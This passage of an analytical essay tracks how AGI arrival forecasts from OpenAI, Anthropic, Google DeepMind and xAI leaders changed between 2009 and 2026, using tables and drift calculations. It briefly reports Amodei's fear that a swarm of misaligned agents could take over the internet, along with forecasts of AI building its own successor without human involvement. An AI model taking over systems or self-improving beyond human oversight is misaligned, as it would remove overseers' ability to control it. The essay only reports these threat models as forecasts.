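| October 2025, Pachocki | Superintelligence | "possible" | Before October 2035 | Five-hour tasks |
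| October 2025, OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | "plausible" goal | March 2028 | Five-hour tasks |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | "strong progress" | March 2028 | Use of agents inside OpenAI |

All the dated forecasts in the table were still open in December 2026.

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders considered something similar to superintelligence conceivable within ten years. In October 2025, Pachocki said superintelligence was possibly "less than a decade away". The latest date implied by the second statement is 29 months later than that implied by the first, which matches the time between them. This does not mean that OpenAI postponed its forecast, because both statements only set an upper limit on what the speakers considered possible. Pachocki could have expected superintelligence much sooner than OpenAI's leaders did in 2023. Such statements give very little information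 about progress, because they can be repeated every year regardless of research results.

The date for AGI moved from 2025 to January 2029 at the latest, and Altman dismissed the earlier date. The date for the automated researcher has not moved, so by September 2026 it was 18 months away, down from 29 when the forecast was made. The larger change since 2023 is in which event OpenAI forecasts.

The newer target is easier to check, and missing a goal set for a particular month would be more embarrassing than missing one set for "a few thousand days". This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI's leaders change targets only to avoid being proved wrong. However, the description of the target has also become milder. Pachocki described a "fully automated" researcher, while OpenAI's September post describes one that "can work under human supervision". These descriptions are compatible, since a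 person can supervise a system that does all the work, but the later one would also cover a system that needs frequent correction. OpenAI has not said how large the projects must be, how often they must succeed or who will decide whether the goal has been met. It judged the intern goal itself, using internal data that outsiders can't inspect.

March 2028 is OpenAI's date for an automated researcher, not for AGI, since research is only one kind of work. An automated researcher might help to build AGI soon afterwards by speeding up research, but OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. The company also forecast something short of AGI in a separate 2025 statement, which jessicata includes in her list, saying it was "pretty confident" of systems capable of "more significant discoveries"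 in 2028 and beyond.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that AGI had arrived, telling reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

He made weaker and stronger versions of the claim. In the most cautious version, he predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. The Next Web quoted a firmer version, "I think we're there", though he left it to readers "to decide for themselves". In a post quoted by Business Today (2026), he wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whether people counted from Astra, its predecessor or "the next one". That last version is almost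 impossible to refute, because it allows for three models and leaves the definition to the reader. The launch materials contained no formal claim to AGI.

Brockman's post had reshared a claim by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and called the claim an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". His complaint about definitions applies to Brockman as well. Marcus then proposed his own ten-point definition and thought Astra met one or two of the points. Business Today reports his count but doesn't list the ten points, so its readers can't check the score. Marcus has some record of setting tests that others can grade. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would, by the end of the year, solve more than four of the tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher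 Miles Brundage, and jessicata judged him correct.

The claim can be tested against the Charter's definition, which requires "highly autonomous" systems and economic breadth but doesn't specify how much autonomy that means. Astra does better on autonomy. Given a goal, it can research a topic, update records, build a website or install and troubleshoot software largely by itself, and OpenAI says it asks questions when a missing detail would materially change the result, as a good employee would. But OpenAI's researchers still had to step in on most of the longer tasks that agents completed. Those figures end in July and mostly describe earlier models, so Astra may need less help.

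The case for economic breadth is much weaker. Everything on the list above happens on a computer, which leaves out building, nursing, cooking and most repair work. Even on a test of automating multi-step office workflows, Astra scored only 41 percent, according to Business Standard. A year earlier, Altman told Die Welt he could imagine AI doing 30 to 40 percent of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future", which would still be less than half. That figure doesn't settle what Astra is capable of, because it refers to tasks that AI actually does, and companies can be slow to adopt a system that already outperforms their staff. But nobody has published evidence that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, and the Charter requires that as well as autonomy.

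Astra comes much closer to meeting the definition Altman gave in *Three Observations*, "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". Unlike the Charter's definition, this one doesn't require autonomy or better-than-human performance, and it refers to "many fields" rather than "most economically valuable work". Whether Altman's January 2025 forecast has come true also depends on the definition. Under the looser one, he could claim that AGI arrived more than two years before the end of the presidential term, but under the Charter's, the forecast remains open until 20 January 2029.

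## Anthropic's forecasts since 2023

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives dates more readily than OpenAI's leaders do, and his estimate of the time remaining has hardly changed. He said two or three years in August 2023, two to three years in January 2025, and one to two years, "maybe one to three", in early 2026. Critics object that the predicted date keeps moving later. The usual reply is that the 2023 remark concerned a much weaker system than the later ones. Anthropic itself has also issued a forecast, with a written definition and a window of only about six months that opened in the autumn of 2026.

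### From an educated person to a country of geniuses

In an August 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei said it depended on the threshold. A model that seemed "like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so could arrive "in two or three years", which means August 2025 to August 2026. He gave no probability. He thought the main thing that could prevent this was a deliberate slowdown for safety reasons by a company, the industry or a government.

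Amodei based his argument mostly on the inputs to training. As companies trained models with more data and computing power, the models' error in predicting text fell smoothly, and he thought this trend was very unlikely to stop. He expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold, while chips and algorithms also improved. But a smooth fall in average error doesn't show when models will gain a particular ability. Amodei acknowledged this, telling Patel that he could sometimes predict the error to several significant figures, but that specific abilities were "very hard to predict".

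He added that a model might pass for an educated person and still be unable to take over most AI research or change how the economy works, and he called the timing of those later steps "a little murky". He had found the range of human ability to be wider than he once expected. The models of 2023 were good at writing a page without the letter E but still made "really dumb mistakes" in fairly simple proofs. If the range is that wide, an AI with a good general education could be far below one that matches the best scientists.

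In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he began measuring AI against the best scientists and said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Fast Company (2024) repeated the date but reported that Amodei calls this "strong AI", and also used "superintelligence" for the same thing. At Davos in January 2025, he gave a range of two to three years, or January 2027 to January 2028.

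A statement Amodei made the following month is more informative because it gives a latest likely date. In an online discussion of his views, Cody Fenwick quoted him as saying that AI would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". "Almost certainly" ought to mean at least 90 percent, so in early 2025 Amodei apparently saw at most a 10 percent chance that powerful AI would arrive after 2030 or never.

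### The company forecast of March 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast was in a formal submission made in the company's name, so it is harder to dismiss as an offhand remark than the dates lab leaders usually give in interviews.

The forecast also included criteria, some of which Patel read back to Amodei about a year later in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*: "intellectual capabilities matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners", the ability to use the interfaces open to people who do digital work, and "the ability to interface with the physical world". They follow the list in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the passage Patel read leaves out the millions of fast copies. That omission makes the forecast somewhat easier to fulfil.

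"Late 2026 or early 2027" is a very narrow window, running from about October 2026 to March 2027, whereas Altman's "few thousand days" allows a range of more than five years. Only a month earlier, Amodei had said "possibly" and allowed for anything up to 2030. A forecaster whose uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on New Year 2027, with a standard deviation of 18 months, would give only a 13 percent chance to arrival inside the window. To give it 50 percent, she would have to cut the standard deviation to about four and a half months. She would then be 95 percent sure of arrival between roughly April 2026 and September 2027, a precision few people claim about a technology two years ahead.

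When Patel asked Amodei about the company's forecast in early 2026, Amodei neither disowned it nor defended its six-month window. He traced the description to *Machines of Loving Grace* and recalled writing there that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". He called this a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be "off by a year or two". He remembered the essay as firmer than it was, since it gave 2026 only as the earliest date. His answer also made the company's forecast much less precise, because an error of two years would be four times as long as the window.

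Anthropic's June 2026 document *When AI builds itself* makes a more cautious forecast, that AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks if the trend holds. The trend is in the length of task a model can complete, which Anthropic estimated was doubling roughly every four months. In January 2026 Amodei cited an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. If that figure doubled every four months from January 2026, it would reach a 40-hour week around the end of February 2027 and two weeks by about June, which is consistent with the forecast.

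But completing long tasks is only one of the properties that define powerful AI, and a 50% success rate on them would be too low for an employee to keep the job. The June forecast is also conditional, unlike the March 2025 window. It doesn't withdraw the earlier date, but it will be easier for the company to defend if powerful AI has not appeared by the spring of 2027.

### Odds and hunches in 2026

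Amodei discussed timing again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away ...", and added that timing deserved its own essay.

Amodei came closer to giving that reasoning in his second interview with Patel, a few weeks later at most. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent. Half of the remaining 10 percent covered disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half covered the possibility that training models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code, won't make them good at tasks nobody can check quickly, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel. He was almost sure that the skill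 would carry over, and said he already saw this happening.

Amodei also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that the wait would be one to two years, or perhaps one to three. At its widest, that range runs from early 2027 to early 2029. Patel had asked him about an AI video editor as good as a person with six months on the job, and Amodei replied that the country of geniuses would be able to do that work. He thought learning on the job might not be a separate obstacle, because a model can already absorb days' worth of human reading in its context window.

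These figures are not fully consistent. Later in the conversation he raised the ten-year probability to "99%, 95%". He also described the slowest scenario he found plausible for AI revenue, in which powerful AI arrives in 2028. Someone who gives even odds to arrival by early 2029 should not treat 2028 as the slow end. He may be more confident in the shorter timeline than "50/50" suggests, since he told Patel, while discussing software, that he was making "much weaker claims here than I believe".

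The comparison with 2025 needs the same caution, because it is hard to say whether Amodei's view changed or only his wording. He went from "almost certainly no later than 2030" to 90 percent by early 2036, which appears to move the late end of his forecast by more than five years in one year. But Patel had framed the question by contrasting one year with ten, and Amodei offered the ten-year figure as the weaker of two claims.

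Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it expected a country of geniuses within three years. Amodei answered that a company has to commit to data centres a year or two ahead, and that it would go bankrupt if it bought enough for $1 trillion in annual revenue but earned only $800 billion. He raised the possibility that the geniuses would come in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and he was also unsure how soon customers would pay for them. This is a reasonable answer, since a company would need to be much more than 50% confident in a particular year to stake its survival on it. But it means Anthropic buys computing power as though the date could easily slip by a year, which is hard to reconcile with the window it gave the White House.

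As an informal test, Amodei said that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed. In early 2026 it was "very clear" to him that the country did not exist.

### From arrival dates to a speed limit

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate a model's capability to the computing power used, continue "for only a year or two longer". That implies a date between June 2027 and June 2028 if the laws hold. As evidence that they will, he cited their record of more than ten years. That record makes a sudden stop in the next two years unlikely. It is weaker evidence that better scores will lead to Nobel-level work in most fields because, as in Altman's scaling argument, the amount of improvement needed is unknown.

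In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had forecast a different event: an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported that he gave this about a 30 percent chance by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his forecast reaches 50 percent around September 2028. The implied annual chance rises from about 19 percent until the end of 2027 to 43 percent during 2028 if it hasn't happened by then (30 of the remaining 70 points). Clark's event is close to the automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028, though OpenAI's latest description allows for human supervision.

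By September, Amodei had begun to argue for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, the main proposal of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety.

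The arrival date now depends partly on whether anyone acts on this. Adding one to two years to Amodei's June range would put powerful AI between June 2028 and June 2030. He had already exempted a deliberate slowdown from his forecast in 2023, so he did not invent the exemption afterwards. It will still make the forecast harder to score, because someone will have to judge whether a late arrival was caused by a deliberate slowdown or by the problem being harder than he thought.

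On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the event Clark forecast. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, quotes Amodei as calling such self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". It also reports that he thought present AI could not yet do it but might be able to in the near future. If Clark's 60 percent is the probability that a lab lets AI build a successor alone, the estimate has to account for labs that could do so but choose not to.

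Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Freedom Bunker gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. That is short relative to a forecast of one to two years, but it is a quarter of the window in the company's March 2025 forecast. Because further training and testing follow pretraining, a model that Anthropic starts in January 2027 is unlikely to be ready by the end of March. For the company's forecast to come true on time, either another lab's model or one that Anthropic has already pretrained would have to meet the criteria.

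### Has the forecast moved?

| Statement | Event | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, Amodei | Seems like an educated person for an hour | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| October 2024, Amodei | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest |
| January 2025, Amodei | Powerful AI, or close to it | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| February 2025, Amodei | Country of geniuses | Possibly 2026 or 2027; almost certainly by 2030 |
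| March 2025, Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026, Amodei | Powerful AI | January 2027 to January 2028 at the earliest |
| Early 2026, Amodei | Country of geniuses | Even odds by early 2028 or early 2029; 90 percent by early 2036 |
| June 2026, Amodei | Powerful AI, if scaling laws hold | June 2027 to June 2028 |

In December 2026, the deadline had passed only for the August 2023 forecast. (Patel told Amodei in early 2026 that it had come true.)

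The objection is that Amodei always says powerful AI is about two or three years away. This is true of the seventeen months from August 2023 to January 2025, when the interval stayed the same. A sentence he wrote in January 2026 also seems to support the objection. It begins "As I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace" and puts powerful AI as little as one to two years away, although that essay was fifteen months old. His earliest date had moved by about a year. That shift proves little, however, because an earliest possible date has to move once it passes, and January 2026 had come without powerful AI.

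Fenwick defended Amodei by comparing his 2023 remark with his February 2025 statement. The 2023 remark was about a model that could pass for an educated person in conversation, while the 2025 statement was about a "country of geniuses". On this view, the two forecasts belong in separate series, and the series for powerful AI starts after the 2023 remark.

The two readings give quite different values for drift, which is the change in the forecast arrival date divided by the time between two forecasts. Drift is 0 if the date stays fixed and 1 if it moves one year later for every year that passes. The figures below use the midpoint of each range and place the second Patel interview in February 2026.

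| Later forecast | Drift since August 2023 (one series) | Drift since January 2025 (powerful AI only) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, "one to two" years | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Early 2026, "one to three" years | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| June 2026, "a year or two" | 0.6 | 0.3 |

For example, the midpoint of the 2023 range is February 2026, and the midpoint of the June 2026 range is December 2027. The midpoint moved 22 months later over 34 months, a drift of about 0.6 months per month. Between January 2025, when the midpoint was July 2027, and June 2026, it moved 5 months later over 17 months, a drift of about 0.3.

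If the drift stays constant, the remaining wait is the forecast distance divided by one minus the drift. Starting from June 2026 with a distance of a year and a half, the single series gives a date of 2030, about two years later than the summer 2028 date from the series for powerful AI alone. An extrapolation from two points is too weak to rely on, and the "one to three" row shows how much a single word can change the result.

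Fenwick's reading is better, since Amodei stated the weaker threshold plainly in 2023 and warned that the harder ones might come later. Earlier in the same interview, however, Amodei had listed some harder thresholds, including AI taking over research from people, and said he suspected they would "all come within a few years". Critics could cite this as an early forecast of something much closer to powerful AI, but it wouldn't help their case much. If "a few" means three to five, the range is August 2026 to August 2028, and its midpoint is only four months before the midpoint of his June 2026 forecast.

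A constant distance would not be irrational in itself. Some events are equally likely in every year until they happen, as with the decay of a radioactive atom, and then the expected wait never gets shorter. If the chance reaches 50 percent after *h* years, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

P(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/h)

If *h* is three years, the chance within ten years is 90 percent, and if *h* is two years, it is 97 percent. Amodei gave Patel nearly the same pairs of figures, probably by coincidence. Someone who held this view of AI could forecast "three years" every year without being inconsistent.

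Amodei, however, described steady progress to Patel, from a smart high-school student's level to a college student's and then to PhD and professional work. He said it had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. If progress toward a fixed point is steady, each passing year should shorten the wait by about a year. If in 2028 he still puts powerful AI one to two years away, and no slowdown explains it, then either progress was slower than he thought or Nobel-level work was further off.

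## Google DeepMind's forecasts since 2009

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis in 2010 and is now its chief AGI scientist, gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2028. His forecast has stayed close to that date since before the company existed. Hassabis's forecast has shifted much more, first to later dates and then back to earlier ones.

### Legg's original forecast

In December 2009 Legg, then a researcher at University College London, reviewed his predictions in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. For ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now gave a fuller distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the mean and a 90 percent chance of a date between 2018 and 2036. The mean was later than the most likely year because he gave some probability to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic.

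Legg plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and expected about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computers would probably be fast enough, so the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He drew on neuroscience to assess this. The brain seemed to use temporal difference learning, in which a learner keeps correcting its predictions of reward, and computer scientists already knew how to program that. The cortex was much less well understood. Legg expected little help from neuroscientists on the cortex for at least five years, but guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for it within ten.

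Legg had data on the growth of computing power, but he said computing power was no longer the main constraint. His date therefore depended mostly on his guess about algorithms, for which he had no comparable trend. One reader, Carl Shulman, objected that equally well-informed people disagreed, so Legg needed a good explanation for assigning a 90 percent probability to an 18-year window. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

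In 2011 he gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*), which is the forecast people now usually quote. He also gave a 10 percent chance by 2018 and a 90 percent chance by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. At the end of that year he said his forecast was unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, a bell curve stretched to the right, with a mode (the most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028.

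Those two numbers fix the whole curve. If the mode and mean are measured in years from the day of the forecast, the median of a log-normal distribution is

median = mode^(1/3) × mean^(2/3)

Measured from the end of 2011, the mode of Legg's curve was about 13 years away and the mean about 16, so the median was about 15 years away, or roughly 2027. The curve reaches 90 percent in about 2036, fourteen years before the 90 percent date he gave elsewhere in 2011. His central date was therefore steady, but his estimate of how late AGI might come varied.

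In December 2025, in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), the mathematician Hannah Fry asked Legg whether he still put the odds of AGI by 2028 at 50-50. He said yes and pointed to his blog from 2009. The drift over the fourteen years since 2011 is zero if measured from the 50 percent date he gave that year, and about 0.1 if measured from the median of the log-normal curve.

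Keeping the same date can still imply a change of opinion, because each year that passes without AGI rules out part of the original distribution and makes the later years more likely. Someone who held Legg's 2011 distribution, and who by the end of 2025 had learned only that AGI had not arrived, would have given about a 35 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and moved their median to 2030. Legg still gave 50 percent. Either he thought progress had been faster than he once expected, or he was repeating a well-known number without recalculating it.

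### Legg's later reasoning and his stages of AGI

In October 2023, Legg gave Patel a somewhat different account of his reasoning, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He said he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use both more valuable, which would give researchers a strong incentive to find them. Better algorithms would in turn make computing power and data more valuable, and attract further investment. Legg expected that in the 2020s it would become possible to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually "unlock AGI". By 2023 he thought training on that scale had become possible.

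This is a better argument than the one Legg published in 2009, because it explains why someone would find the algorithms and roughly when. But in 2009 he wrote at length about neuroscience and didn't mention the growth of data. He may have left out something he had long believed, or he may have later remembered the part that turned out to matter as more central to his thinking than it was. The argument also doesn't show that data on that scale is enough. Models have passed the threshold he named, but in 2025 he still said they lacked several abilities.

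Legg told Patel that if someone said to him in 2029 that his forecast had been wrong, he would answer, "Come on, I said 50% chance." Because he gave a 50% probability, the forecast is hard to score by itself, no matter how long he has held it.

His definition has stayed about the same since 2023. AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. On the company's podcast he called this "minimal AGI" and placed two further stages above it:

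- Full AGI covers everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies.
- Artificial superintelligence goes far beyond that. Legg admitted that every definition of it he had tried had significant problems.

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, though it could be one or five. He expected full AGI three to six years after that, and thought it would come within a decade. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* keeps the word "minimal" in its headline. Without it, readers could take the forecast to be for full AGI, which Legg expected several years later.

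Legg would test for minimal AGI in two phases. The system first attempts thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and failing any of them disqualifies it. If it passes, a team spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and may inspect the system's inner workings to find one. If the team finds none, Legg would accept that minimal AGI had arrived for practical purposes.

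The second phase guards against a developer who trains a system on the test. But it also makes the result depend on the searchers' skill and how long they look, and the word "typically" is open to dispute for any task that many people find hard. Still, this criterion is far more usable than those most lab leaders offer. According to Legg, models would have failed the test in late 2025 because they struggled, for example, to judge whether a blue car was really smaller than a red one or only further away, and to count the lines that met at one point of a diagram.

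### Hassabis's dates, out and back

The statements below are personal forecasts. Hassabis made all but the last as chief executive of DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023. In August 2026 he became Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair and left daily management, according to Exame (2026).

| Date | What he said | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade" | By May 2033 |
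| October 2024 | A decade | About October 2034 |
| January 2025 | Three to five years | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | March 2030 to March 2035 |
| June 2025, London | Five to ten years | June 2030 to June 2035 |
| June 2025, interview | "Will begin to happen in 2030" | 2030, if he meant AGI itself |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | December 2030 to December 2035 |
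| January 2026 | Five to ten years | January 2031 to January 2036 |
| February 2026 | Within five years; also five to eight | By February 2031; February 2031 to February 2034 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| About June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

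The first entry comes from a conference where Hassabis saw no reason for progress to slow and thought it might accelerate (Fortune, 2023). The "decade" of October 2024 is Varanasi's paraphrase of remarks at the Times Tech Summit, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis explains what needs to happen*. Shacknews' *Google Deepmind CEO believes artificial general intelligence (AGI) will emerge* relays CNBC's report of the March 2025 briefing. ClickZ's *Demis Hassabis on the Frontier of Intelligence* covers the London talk in June.

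The other June 2025 entry is doubtful. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes Hassabis as telling an interviewer that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". In the same interview, Hassabis described what AGI might bring, including cures for terrible diseases, new energy sources and travel to the stars. He may have been referring to these benefits, since "begin to happen" fits a gradual process better than the arrival of a system. If so, he was implying AGI by 2030 at the latest, which would be hard to reconcile with the five to ten years he gave in London on 2 June.

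The drift in Hassabis's forecasts depends almost entirely on which two statements one compares. His October 2026 range lies entirely inside his January 2025 range, and the midpoints are three months apart, a drift of only 0.14 over 21 months. His dates moved much more in between. From March 2025 to January 2026 he kept saying "five to ten years", so his dates moved later exactly as fast as time passed, a drift of 1. From January to October 2026 the midpoint moved 51 months earlier in nine months, a drift of about −5.7.

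The shift to later dates rests on one interview, from January 2025. Without that remark, the series is simpler: it starts at about a decade, stays at five to ten years through 2025 and shortens in 2026. There's no good reason to discard the remark, since it is on record and he qualified it with "probably". But he may have meant much the same thing in January and March 2025. Both ranges include five years, and a forecaster whose median was early 2030 could have given either, depending on whether she wanted to stress the earlier or later possibilities.

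Most of the statements are compatible with a date around 2030 or soon after, as is the founders' 2010 estimate of 20 years. The October 2026 range is the first to end clearly before 2030, so it may be a bigger change than its closeness to the January 2025 range suggests.

Hassabis's definition of AGI is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal version. In December 2025, Legg's figures implied full AGI between about 2031 and 2034, and Hassabis's range ran from late 2030 to late 2035. The two founders more or less agreed, although Legg's date of 2028 and Hassabis's "five to ten years" sounded several years apart. Legg said on the podcast that he often finds such agreement when he questions people whose dates differ from his. By October 2026, Hassabis expected his version of AGI at least a year before the earliest date Legg's figures had implied for full AGI.

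### What Hassabis thinks is missing

In December 2025 Hassabis told Axios that AGI would require scaling up existing models "at a minimum", and probably one or two more big breakthroughs. He meant advances as big as the Transformer (the network design behind current language models) or AlphaGo (the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016).

In the April 2026 podcast interview that The Decoder reported, he listed much the same gaps as in February (continual learning, long-term planning and consistency) and added the need for better memory. Tom's Guide reported that he gave a similar list in another April interview and added reasoning, since models that solve difficult mathematics can still make basic logical mistakes.

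Legg explained the connection between continual learning and memory to Patel by comparing models with brains. A model's context window resembles working memory, which holds what is happening now. Its weights resemble the cortex, which absorbs general patterns slowly. People also have a system in between, episodic memory, which lets them hear a name once and remember it the next day. Models lack this system, and longer context windows only partly make up for it.

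Legg thought the solution would be to change the architecture, because learning one fact quickly and learning general patterns slowly are different problems with conflicting demands. On Google DeepMind's podcast, he described a possible design that first stores new information where the system can look it up, and later trains the underlying model on it. He saw no fundamental obstacle to any of the missing abilities.

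Consistency is a different kind of gap, since the system already has the ability but does not use it reliably. Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time.

Some gaps seem to have closed. In October 2024, Varanasi reported, Hassabis listed six traits that the systems after chatbots would need: planning, acting, reasoning, better memory, personalization and the use of tools. By 2026 agents could act and use tools, and he no longer named either as missing. Planning, memory and reasoning were still on his lists. The comparison is rough, because in 2024 he was describing the next generation of agents and in 2026 he was describing what was still missing for AGI.

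The need for breakthroughs is harder to reconcile with a range of two to three years. For illustration, if breakthroughs of this size came at random, on average one every five years, the expected wait would be five years for one and ten years for two, which happens to match the range Hassabis was giving in December 2025. The chance of at least one within three years would be 45 percent, and the chance of at least two would be 12 percent. Hassabis could hold the shorter range with much confidence only if he believed that such advances now come faster or that ordinary improvements will be enough.

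His comments in May 2026 lean toward the latter. He told Axios that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, though he also said he had chosen some of his language to provoke urgency. He cited agents, and called their next year "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. He also saw "soft self-improvement", with coding agents making engineers much more productive, but said systems were not yet improving by themselves. None of this shows that anyone has solved continual learning. If Hassabis's list from April still holds and every item is essential, researchers would have until late 2029 at most, under his October range, to solve them all and combine the solutions in one system.

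### The Einstein test

The two reported versions of Hassabis's Einstein test have different cut-off dates and different targets. In Kanchwala's, a system trained on knowledge up to 1911 has to derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In Exame's, the cut-off is 1901 and the target is Einstein's work of 1905.

By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and begun to extend it to gravity, so a system with that cut-off could build on his work and would have one very hard theory to finish. A system with a 1901 cut-off would have none of that work, and would have to explain the photoelectric effect and the jittering of particles in a liquid as well as produce special relativity. But Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had come close to special relativity by 1905, so at least that part was within reach of more than one physicist.

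Either version is attractive because physicists already know the answer and can check it. If a system writes down Einstein's equations, it has clearly succeeded, while a new theory proposed today might have to wait years for an experiment. The system also can't have copied the result, provided the developers keep all later text out of its training data, including modern introductions and footnotes added to old books.

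A failure would be harder to interpret. Language models learn from trillions of words and word fragments, and far less text survives from before 1911. A system might fail because it had too little training text, even if the same design would make discoveries when trained on modern data. The experimenters also have to decide what to ask. If they tell the system to reconcile gravity with special relativity, they have already supplied the question, and Hassabis counts posing a good question among the abilities that AI lacks.

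Legg's minimal AGI would not have to pass the Einstein test, since, as he told Fry, the typical person is no Einstein. In 2023 he thought that models would not go truly beyond their training data until they could search through possibilities, as AlphaGo did when it found a move that human players considered very unlikely. A Go program can check whether its search is succeeding because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but a physicist working on general relativity in 1911 had no comparable check until the theory was nearly complete. If Hassabis regards the Einstein test as a condition for AGI, his October forecast implies that a system will be able to do this kind of work by late 2029.

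## Forecasts from xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, forecasts when AI will be smarter than any single person and when it will be smarter than all people combined. In April 2024 he thought the second would probably happen within five years, and in July 2026 he still thought it was about five years away. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft have mostly given dates for narrower events, such as AI writing code or doing office tasks. Those dates are sooner, but we can learn less about AGI from them.

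### Musk's forecasts since 2023

According to Entrepreneur (2024), Musk predicted in 2023 that superintelligence would arrive in five to six years, which would be 2028 or 2029. On 13 March 2024 he posted on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all humans combined. ModernGhana's *AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029* quotes the post in full, but its own summary changes "next year" to "within the next couple of years".

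Musk repeated both forecasts on 8 April in a live interview with Nicolai Tangen, who heads Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Slashdot's *Musk Predicts AI Will Overtake Human Intelligence Next Year* reports that he expected AI smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", and AI more capable than all humans within five years. HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024) quotes him as saying that AGI, if it meant AI "smarter than the smartest human", was "probably next year, within two years". "Next year" puts the deadline at the end of 2025, and "within two years" puts it at April 2026.

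His forecast depended on the supply of electricity and chips, and a shortage of advanced chips was already hampering xAI's training of Grok 2, the next version of its chatbot. The evidence he gave Tangen was that AI was advancing faster than any technology he had seen. Like Altman's argument from scaling, this covers the speed of progress but not how far AI still has to go.

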